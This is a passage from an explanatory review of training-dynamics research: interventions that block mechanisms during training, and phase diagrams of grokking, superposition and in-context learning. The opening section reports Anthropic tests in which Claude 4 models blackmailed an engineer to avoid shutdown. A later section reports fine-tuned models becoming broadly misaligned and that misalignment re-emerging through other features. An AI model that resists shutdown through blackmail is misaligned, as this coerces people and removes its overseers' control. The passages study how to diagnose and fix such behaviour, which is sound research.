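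Anthropic's study of blackmail comes closest to explaining a serious fault in a deployed model. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from training on other skills. Or safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, might not have covered situations where the model acts on its own with software tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about rogue AI.

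They favour the last explanation, partly because of experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not involve blackmail. Training on a larger set that also included documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the AI had a name other than Claude.

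The researchers also varied the chat examples. About 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three tests from 22% to only 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked equally well. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

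These results show clearly which data repairs the fault, but less clearly what caused it. Extra training on good examples could overcome bad behaviour whatever its cause. To rule out the other two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour kept falling when they continued training with reinforcement learning. But that experiment used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so it could not show whether training for coding or other skills had caused the blackmail. A more direct test would start from one checkpoint and train some copies with the skill-related tasks and some without them.

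The study also shows that changing the training data can remove one bad behavior without removing the trait behind it. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who measured only blackmail would have concluded that the problem was solved.

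Developers rarely repeat a whole training run because it is expensive, and they usually change many things between one model and the next. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it was fixing or removing training tasks that reward misaligned behaviour while also expanding its alignment training. If its next model behaves better, comparing it with the old one won't show which change helped.

Experiments on smaller or further fine-tuned models fill part of this gap by showing what a kind of data can do. They don't show whether a deployed model was trained on enough of that data to have the same effect. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model became misaligned only when at least a quarter of the health advice was wrong, and with code, even a mild effect required three quarters of the answers to be insecure. A developer can search its own data for such a concentration, as OpenAI did for goblins.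 It can then repeat only the suspect stage without that data, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with OLMo 2, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

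## What happens when a mechanism is blocked while the network is learning?

Researchers can test what has to form inside a network before a behaviour appears by interfering with the network while it trains. They keep the data and the task the same, prevent a particular structure from forming or supply it ready-made, and see whether the skill still develops. Editing the training text can show which documents lead to a behaviour, but not what has to form inside the network first.

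The method suits cases like Trott's work on ambiguous words, where certain attention heads began to matter at about the time a skill appeared.

### A penalty on syntax

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested such a case in BERT. Some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. In all three training runs, this *syntactic attention* rose abruptly at about 20,000 to 30,000 steps, while the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the networks improved on BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A network passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

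The order of events suggests that grammatical skill depends on syntactic attention. Yet among the 25 finished BERT copies that Sellam and colleagues had released, the ones with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error in filling in blanked-out words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention between words $i$ and $j$ in any head. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds.

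| Syntactic attention | Word error, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Word error, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Under the permanent penalty, neither syntactic attention nor grammar made its usual jump, and word prediction worsened by far more than the spread between seeds. The drop in grammar is less certain, at a little under two standard errors at both points. The penalised networks stayed above 50% on grammar, so they learned some of it in another way. Rewarding syntactic attention did not clearly improve grammar and made word prediction much worse.

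Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps gave slightly lower error than ordinary training at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that brief suppression improves the model, but they chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest error at 100,000, which biases that comparison in favor of brief suppression. Longer suppression weakened the later rise in syntactic attention, and long enough suppression prevented it.

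The penalty may also have affected more than syntactic attention. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, and the penalised networks paid less attention to nearby words in general. The team acknowledges that the true cause could be something else closely tied to syntactic attention. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated.

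### Building an induction head in parts

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model may answer "Cairo". Much of the research on how models do this concerns *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

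Suppose a story mentions Anna Petrov and "Anna" later appears again. An earlier head, the *previous-token head*, has already added to "Petrov" the information that "Anna" came before it. The induction head attends to "Petrov" because of that information and makes it the likely next word. Together the two heads form an *induction circuit*.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts the original evidence from Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads formed in small networks just as the networks became better at using a long context, and that removing the heads undid some of that gain. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result in larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Switching off every induction head reduced them to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while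 switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

These results don't explain why the heads form so suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using networks with two layers of attention heads. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with a label each, then repeated one character, and the network had to give its label. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so a network could not memorise them. At first the networks guessed between the two labels in the sequence and scored 50%. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

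The second layer had eight heads, and all of them became induction heads to some degree. Most of them looked useless in lesion tests, where removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and removing any other had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues then trained new networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Whichever head they chose, the network learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network did. The extra heads are therefore unnecessary for the task but speed up learning.

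Singh and colleagues studied the sudden jump with *clamping*, which fixes chosen activations throughout training. The method was inspired by optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control neurons with light. They supplied parts of a working induction circuit from the first step and watched the network learn the rest. They identified three parts: passing on the previous token, matching the current token to an earlier one, and copying the label to the output. With the first two in place, the network learned copying without a jump. With only the first, the jump remained but took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

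A simplified version of the team's toy model shows how three gradual processes can produce a jump. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the quality of the three parts, from 0 to 1, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. The push that training gives to $a$ is

$$bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three parts start at 0.1, the push on $a$ is about 0.01. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9, which is ninety times as strong. Improving one part hardly lowers the loss while the others are poor, so learning is slow until all three are good enough to speed one another up.

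Clamping also separated two causes of delay. Adding characters to the training set slowed the matching part, and adding labels slowed the copying part. In an ordinary run, both changes delay the jump, so the causes would be hard to tell apart.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tested the opposite intervention, allowing the network to learn only the mechanism. It described a minimal network by 19 numbers, three of which together make an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head still formed, slightly sooner than when training could change all 19.

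### Less copying, but still learning from examples

Experiments on small networks with artificial tasks can't show whether real language models need induction heads to develop in-context learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this in a model with one billion weights. They trained it on ordinary text but excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying (31.7% of the text). The model still received those tokens as input but was not rewarded for predicting them, so strictly speaking the experiment changed the training objective.

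The intervention greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the altered model continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the loss of copying. By the end of training, the ordinary model had 12 strong matching heads out of 128, while the altered model had developed only one, without any sudden jump.

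The team then gave both models 34 tasks whose answers a model has to generate, such as naming a capital. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some tasks, the right answer happened to appear among the examples in the prompt. When the researchers removed such examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, so some of the ordinary model's success had come from copying. The two models also began to improve at similar points in training.

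This is good evidence that the sudden formation of induction heads is not a precondition for this kind of in-context learning. It doesn't show that the model could learn in context without any induction heads, because some weaker ones remained. Both models were poor at many of the tasks. The main comparison used one seed per recipe, although two further runs with different seeds showed similar trends.

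Şahin and colleagues also looked at *function-vector heads*, which matter more than induction heads for such tasks. These heads still developed in the altered model, even though earlier work had found that some heads start out as induction heads and seem to turn into function-vector heads later.

### Needed early, idle later

A lesion in the finished network can also miss a structure that mattered only at the start. Many image networks contain *class-selective* units, which respond mainly to one category of picture. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measure this as

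$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average response to its favourite category and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for beagles and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 during training. Networks penalized from the beginning ended up significantly less accurate, while networks penalized after the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures) did almost as well as normal ones. Without the penalty, selectivity in those layers rose sharply during the first epoch and then declined. In a finished network, switching off the most selective units in those layers did less harm than switching off random ones, so testing only the finished network could wrongly suggest that selectivity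 there serves no purpose.

Selective units in a finished network therefore look vestigial, like the tailbone in Saphra's comparison. But part of the harm from the penalty may have come from disturbing the network at a fragile moment, because strongly *rewarding* selectivity in the first few epochs also lowered accuracy. When the team lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs.

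A finished network can also rely heavily on a part that it could have learned without. Singh and colleagues trained some networks with a single second-layer head. Such a network could not do the task without that head, but any of the other seven would have worked if training had started with it instead. A lesion measures how much the finished network relies on a part, but it doesn't show whether the network could have learned without that part.

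### Early damage that lasts

A *critical period* is a stretch of early development in which a temporary deficit can do permanent harm. A child with an untreated cataract may never see well with that eye, even after surgery. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in networks. They changed the training pictures, which also kept the lower layers from learning to use fine detail.

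In one experiment, researchers trained a convolutional network to classify pictures 32 pixels wide. They first trained it on blurred pictures, made by shrinking each one to 8 pixels wide and enlarging it again, and then on clear pictures for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on clear pictures. To find when the network was most sensitive, they applied the blur for only 40 epochs and varied when it started. The blur did the most damage around epoch 30, while the network was learning fastest, and little or none later.

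Networks recovered fully from upside-down pictures and from shuffled labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because the network learned from blurred pictures that there is no fine detail, but learned nothing about pictures from noise. Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the output depended on each layer's weights. After a long period of blur, the network relied mostly on its top layer, and it did not shift back to the middle layers when the pictures became clear.

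*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in much simpler networks and showed that these periods depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data. Critical periods therefore don't require anything specific to biology.

But the damage may be less permanent than it looked. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect in another network, ResNet-18, whose learning rate shrank by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs of degraded pictures, the rate was about 5% of its starting value, so the network had to relearn in very small steps. When Pawlak reset the rate as the clear pictures arrived, the gap nearly closed. Achille and colleagues had found a critical period with a constant learning rate too, but a constant rate can also be too low for recovery.

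The reset worked less well when only some categories had started out degraded. The network kept confusing those categories with others, and this did not always show in its overall accuracy.

Early blur may even help some learners. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a hypothesis that newborns' poor eyesight encourages the brain to combine information over larger areas and so recognise whole objects. An infant's sight sharpens gradually, whereas the blur in these experiments ended all at once, and this difference could matter.

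### When the network finds another way

Blocking one mechanism can encourage another. In the BERT experiment, networks under the syntax penalty had their own early improvement at about 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues think that these networks learned to use a word's wider context instead of its grammatical neighbours. Their predictions improved first with long stretches of text and only later with short ones. The two strategies seem to compete, because networks that had already adopted the wider-context strategy no longer showed the usual jump in syntactic attention. The networks did worst when the team lifted the penalty in the middle of that early improvement.

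Substitutes can also appear late, as in work on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found internal features that made a model misaligned when they turned them up. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to stop fine-tuning from strengthening such features in the first place. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on bad advice or insecure code and kept a frozen copy of the original for comparison. For features that promote misalignment, the added penalty is

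$$\lambda \sum_{k} \max\left(0,\; z_k^{\text{now}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$. It is zero unless a feature becomes more active than it was in the original model.

The penalty cut misaligned answers on other subjects by 93%, averaged over six kinds of bad data and two seeds. The models still learned to give the bad advice, with about 4% lower success. This supports the claim that the features help spread misalignment during training. Turning up the features in a finished model could not show this.

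With much longer fine-tuning, however, the misalignment returned even though the penalty was still applied. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that the network was now producing it through other features or layers. The blocked features would have seemed necessary after a short run, but the longer run suggests they were only the easiest way for the network to learn the behaviour. The gain from briefly suppressing syntax also disappeared with longer training, so experimenters who block a mechanism need to compare the networks at several points, including well after the skill normally appears.

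## What do maps of training conditions explain?

Some of the results so far depended on settings or on the length of training. Grid cells vanished when the target's width changed, and the benefit of briefly suppressing syntactic attention disappeared by the end of a longer run. Comparing two training recipes can easily miss this dependence because it tests only two combinations of conditions. Some researchers therefore train networks under a range of conditions and map what each combination produces. They call the map a *phase diagram*, after the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam. A *phase* is a region of the map where networks behave alike or use the same mechanism.

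### How researchers draw a map

Suppose the researchers with the duck photographs vary two conditions: the share $u$ of duck pictures that show water, and the factor $v$ by which the first layer shrinks each picture. Five values of each give 25 cells, and ten seeds per cell make 250 networks. The researchers classify every network as relying on water or not, using the same test as before, and work out the share $p(u,v)$ that does so in each cell. The boundary between the two phases is the line where

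$$p(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The original contrast compared two of these cells, and the map also shows how far the effect extends. For example, networks trained on sharp pictures might start to rely on water only when 90% of the duck photographs show it, while networks trained on tiny pictures might do so at 60%. The boundary would then slope, because the less detail a network gets, the weaker the clue it will rely on.

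If $p$ jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between neighbouring cells, a small change in the recipe can reverse the result. In cells near the boundary, a share of one half may mean that each network clearly shows one outcome or the other, or that every network shows some of both and the test splits them arbitrarily.

### When features share a unit

Researchers often find network units that respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mapped when this happens in networks small enough to analyse by hand.

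Their smallest network has to reproduce two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, after squeezing them through a single unit $h$:

$$h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad x_i' = \max(0,\; w_i h + b_i).$$

Each feature takes a random value between 0 and 1 with probability $q$, and is zero otherwise. An error on the second feature counts $I$ times as much as an error on the first. Elhage and colleagues varied $I$ from 0.1 to 10 and $q$ from 1 down to 0.01.

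The network has three sensible options. It can give the unit to either feature and guess the average value of the other, or it can store both, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. If only the first feature is present, the unit is positive, and the second output would be negative, so the network correctly sets it to zero. Sharing fails only when both features are present. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, the unit holds 0.3, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Leaving out the offsets $b_i$ in the sharing case, which simplifies the calculation slightly, the average errors are:

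| Option | Average error |
|---|---|
| Keep the first feature only | $I\,(q/3 - q^2/4)$ |
| Keep the second feature only | $q/3 - q^2/4$ |
| Store both in one unit | $(1+I)\,q^2/6$ |

Dropping a feature costs something whenever that feature appears, but sharing costs something only when both appear at once, which happens with probability $q^2$. Sharing therefore wins when features are rare. For $I \le 1$, it wins when

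$$q < \frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

If the two features matter equally, the boundary is at $q \approx 0.57$. If the second matters a tenth as much, the boundary is at 0.16, because keeping the second feature helps little and can interfere with the first.

Elhage and colleagues drew one map from exact losses like these and another from trained networks, and both showed abrupt changes between the options. Since the calculation has no adjustable constants, the agreement is good evidence that this trade-off explains the phases, at least in this network. At each point on the second map, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. This reduces noise but hides how often a seed leads to a poor solution.

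Whether the sharing phase exists depends on the architecture. Networks without the step that sets negative outputs to zero never stored more features than they had units, however rare the features were. With that step, larger networks packed features in increasingly complex arrangements. When five features had to fit into two units and were always present, the network kept the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to the toy model, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

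### Memorising sums or learning to add

A network that learns arithmetic from examples can memorise them or find a rule that also works on new ones. Sometimes it memorises first and generalises much later, which researchers call *grokking*. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) maps the conditions under which this happens.

Their simplest network turns each number into a list of adjustable values, its *embedding*, adds the embeddings of the two numbers, and passes the result to a *decoder* that produces the answer. There are 55 different sums of two numbers from 0 to 9, and the networks trained on 45 of them. Liu and colleagues varied how fast the embeddings and the decoder learned. They also varied *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero during training. They then sorted the networks by when they passed 90% accuracy on the training sums and on the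 held-out ones:

| Phase | Training sums, within 100,000 steps | New sums, within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, but later than that |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |
| Confusion | No | No |

Networks memorised when the decoder learned fast and the embeddings learned slowly. They generalised promptly when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder. Grokking lay between these two regions on the maps, so Liu and colleagues attribute it to badly chosen settings. A single run that grokked would not have shown this, because the delay in generalising might have come from the arithmetic task itself.

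They also predicted where one boundary would fall. If 6 + 8 is in the training set and the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder will get 5 + 9 right without having seen it. Training on two sums with equal totals pushes their combined embeddings together, so each such pair acts as an equation the embeddings must satisfy. With enough equations, the only solution is to space the numbers evenly along a line. The chance that a training set has enough equations should rise steeply when it contains about 40% of all possible sums. In trained networks, the time needed to form the line changed sharply at about the same percentage.

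The maps for other networks had the same four phases, but the settings had different effects. A transformer that learned addition modulo 53 generalised much sooner with some weight decay, which had not helped the simple network. Liu and colleagues think this is because the transformer's embeddings were much larger. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) speculates that memorising is easy to start but needs ever larger weights, until weight decay balances it and the network slowly moves to a general rule.

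### Two ways to add on a clock

In other maps, every network gives the right answers, and the phases differ only in how the networks compute them. One example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a twelve-hour clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. *Progress measures for grokking* found transformers that do these sums by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the Clock and found a second, the Pizza.

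The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all equal 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each total has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is nearest to. This doesn't work for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different totals but the same midpoint. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings.

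The Clock requires the network to multiply values, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore introduced an *attention rate*, which runs from 0 (every number gets the same fixed attention) to 1 (normal attention). They gave each network a random attention rate and a random width between 32 and 512.

Zhong and colleagues classified the networks with two measures. The first is how symmetrically the output responds to small changes in the two inputs, which is close to 100% for the Pizza. The second is how little the network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers. This measure is low for the Pizza because its outputs are less confident when the numbers are nearly opposite. At a fixed width, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks needed a higher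 rate to switch, and the boundary between Pizza and Clock was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its ordinary layers more than its attention.

The task alone doesn't determine whether a network learns the Clock, because which of the two methods it learns depends on the balance between two parts of the architecture.

### The data that teach learning from examples

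In-context learning may compete with *in-weights learning*, in which a network relies on associations stored in its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which kinds of data favour each. Their networks saw eight handwritten characters with labels and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. In *bursty* sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead read its label from the sequence.

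The researchers then tested each ability alone, using new characters with random labels for in-context learning and familiar characters that were missing from the first eight for in-weights learning. A higher share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of sequences bursty, had the same two effects. Giving each character several possible labels or more varied drawings also strengthened in-context learning, apparently because both changes make memorising harder.

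When some characters were much more common than others, networks memorised the common ones and used the context for new ones, though they never memorised the rare ones. The best balance between the two abilities came when the second most common character appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, which is roughly how word frequencies fall off in many languages. Recurrent networks with as many weights did not learn in context from the same data, so the data were not sufficient either.

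Chan and colleagues mostly varied one condition at a time, so they mapped only strips of the space of training conditions. They could tell that in-context learning required both burstiness and many characters, but not how much more of one would make up for less of the other.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, located a boundary more precisely. Each prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and an output, a weighted sum of the eight plus noise. A task was one set of hidden weights, and the training data contained a fixed number of tasks. A memorising solver would treat the hidden weights as one of the sets used in training. A general solver would estimate them from the examples with *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method.

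When trained on few tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising solver and did badly on new tasks. When trained on many, it behaved like the general solver, even though this made it slightly worse on its training tasks than it could have been. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of each task brought the transformer closer to the memorising solver below the threshold and closer to the general one above it. This reversal marks the threshold better than a cut-off would, because nobody has to choose a number. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks. More weight decay lowered the threshold, and more layers or larger embeddings raised it.

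### Four algorithms and a moving boundary

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 symbols, each from one of between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten symbols. A network can predict the next symbol in four ways:

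| | Matches the sequence to chains from training | Uses only the current sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts single symbols** | Finds the chains with similar symbol frequencies and applies their rules | Predicts the symbols that have been common so far |
| **Counts pairs of symbols** | Finds the chains with similar transitions and applies their rules | Predicts what has usually followed the current symbol |

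The researchers used two tests to tell the methods apart. In the first, they shuffled a sequence, which destroys information about pairs but keeps the count of each symbol, so it only disturbs networks that use pairs. In the second, they gave each network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly generated ones. If so, the network was relying on chains from training. As a check, they fitted each network's predictions with a weighted mixture of the four methods. The fit was nearly perfect, and the method with the most weight in each region matched the one the tests had found.

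The map covered the number of training chains and the number of training steps, and it had four regions. With few chains, networks matched sequences to the training chains. With many chains and enough training, they counted pairs in the current sequence, which also works on new chains. The change to counting came as induction heads formed.

Other design choices moved the boundaries. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it counted pairs in the current sequence, probably because it had more room to memorise chains. With only two symbols instead of ten, the network almost never counted pairs in this way, even with 2,048 chains. When each token named both a symbol and the transition that led to it, the single-symbol matching phase disappeared, since counting pairs was no longer harder.

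For an intermediate number of chains, the phase also depended on when training stopped. Networks first matched sequences to the training chains, then counted pairs in the current sequence, and after about 1,000 steps slowly went back to matching. Their loss fell smoothly throughout, and only their performance on new chains got worse, because matching works better than counting on the training chains but fails on others.

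Chan and colleagues had seen in-context learning fade in some of their runs. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied this on data that networks could solve by either in-context or in-weights learning. In transformers of several sizes and on several datasets, in-context learning appeared and then gave way to in-weights learning while the training loss kept falling.

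A difference between two recipes at one training step can have several explanations. Suppose a network trained with recipe A can learn in context at step 2,000 and one trained with recipe B cannot. Recipe B may never produce the skill, may produce it later, or may have produced it earlier and then lost it. Mapping saved checkpoints with training steps on one axis distinguishes these cases.

### Predicting where the boundary lies

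A fitted map describes the runs it was fitted to. Zhong and colleagues drew their line between the Clock and Pizza algorithms with a statistical fit, which gives no information about networks outside the range they tried. A formula based on the causes of the change can be tested, and possibly refuted, by training networks under new conditions.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed such a formula for in-context learning. One of their three tasks uses urns of coloured balls. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one of $D$ urns, and the network predicts the colour of the next ball. If there are eight colours and the first eight draws are six red and two blue, a general solver that uses no information about the urns gives red a probability of $(6+1)/(8+8)$, or about 0.44. A memorising solver infers which of the $D$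 urns probably produced the draws. It may put nearly all its probability on the urn with 75% red balls, and so give red a probability of about 0.75.

The theory treats the network as a blend of the two solvers. After $N$ training steps, the memorising solver's weight in the blend is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\,\beta} - K_G^{\,\beta}\big).$$

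The first term depends on how well each solver fits the training urns. $\Delta L(D)$ is the amount by which the memorising solver's loss on them is lower than the general solver's, and this advantage counts for more as training goes on. The second term depends on how complex the two solvers are, measured by $K_M$ and $K_G$. The memorising solver becomes more complex with every urn it has to store. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each solver's complexity by compressing its code and data and taking the smallest file size. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks.

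The boundary is where $\eta = 0$. Solving for $N$ gives the step at which a network switches from the general solver to the memorising one:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\,\beta} - K_G^{\,\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, so the outer power is 2. If adding urns doubles the complexity term and halves the advantage in fit, the fraction becomes four times as large, and the switch comes 16 times as late.

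The formula accounts for both effects seen earlier. Early in training, complexity matters more than fit, and the network generalises. Later, the memorising solver's better fit outweighs its complexity, and in-context learning fades. More tasks make the memorising solver more complex and so delay the switch, perhaps beyond the end of any practical run.

The three constants were fitted to checkpoints from 11 training runs, and the formula also predicted networks trained under conditions left out of the fit. Across 72 maps with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes, its predictions for regression accounted for 97% of the variation on average ($R^2 = 0.97$), and it did about as well on the other tasks. It also predicted that the time before in-context learning fades would grow faster than in proportion to the number of urns, a new prediction that turned out to be largely right.

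Two details weaken this last success. For that experiment, the researchers lowered the learning rate during training because this made the networks follow the theory more closely, and the last two switches still came later than predicted. The formula also doesn't predict how a wider network will behave, because the researchers found $\beta$ by fitting it. The fitted $\beta$ shrank as width grew, which means a smaller penalty on complexity and more memorising. This agrees with the wide networks that Park and colleagues trained.

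The theory also conflicts with a result from Raventós and colleagues, who reported that networks above the task threshold only move closer to the general solver as training continues. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 tasks reflects how long Raventós and colleagues trained their networks, and longer training would move it. But networks might never switch to memorising if the training set were so varied that the two solvers gave almost the same answers, because memorising would then have almost no advantage in fit.

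Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they studied tasks with only two plausible solvers, and that file size is a crude guide to how hard a solver is for a transformer to implement. The formula also predicts only which of the solvers researchers already know should win, so it can't reveal a new one. The Pizza, for example, was unknown until researchers examined a network's internals.

### What a boundary depends on

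The boundaries on a map depend partly on how researchers classify the networks. Liu and colleagues classified a run as grokking if it reached 90% accuracy on new sums at least 1,000 steps after reaching 90% on training sums. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same four phases, but counts a run as grokking if accuracy on new examples is below 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. Suppose a network reaches 95% on its training sums at step 500, when it scores 60% on new sums, and does not pass 90% on new sums until step 3,000. This run counts as grokking under the first definition but as comprehension under the second.

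Researchers also choose which networks appear on the map. Zhong and colleagues' main map shows only the one-layer networks that arranged the numbers in clear circles, which were 34% of those that learned the task. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and adding them made the map noisier. Among networks with two to four layers, at most 12% had clear circles. The neat boundary between Clock and Pizza therefore describes a minority of the networks.

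Even the number of phases can depend on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that Clock and Pizza networks both combine several groups of units, each of which favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, until one answer stands out. At that level they use one algorithm and the boundary between them disappears, but it remains when describing how a particular layer does its part. Similarly, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues and measures how many the network stores. The networks with overlapping features then fall into two phases, one that stores only some features and one that stores them all.

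A map's results can depend on conditions that it holds fixed. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* maps the effects of learning rate and weight decay at each of seven sizes of the circular number line, from 97 to 1,997. As the size increased, memorisation occurred at fewer settings and then at none, while comprehension became more common. Grokking appeared mostly at intermediate sizes. Someone with only the map for 97 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which settings cause memorisation.

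Such maps are much less certain to apply to large language models. Researchers know every network's position on a toy map because they chose the number of urns or chains. Nobody knows how many distinct "tasks" a few trillion words of web text contain, so nobody can say which side of a threshold a commercial model falls on. Web text also mixes common and rare tasks, and one model could be memorising some while generalising on others. The toy results do suggest further experiments, such as testing whether wider models need more varied data before they learn in context.

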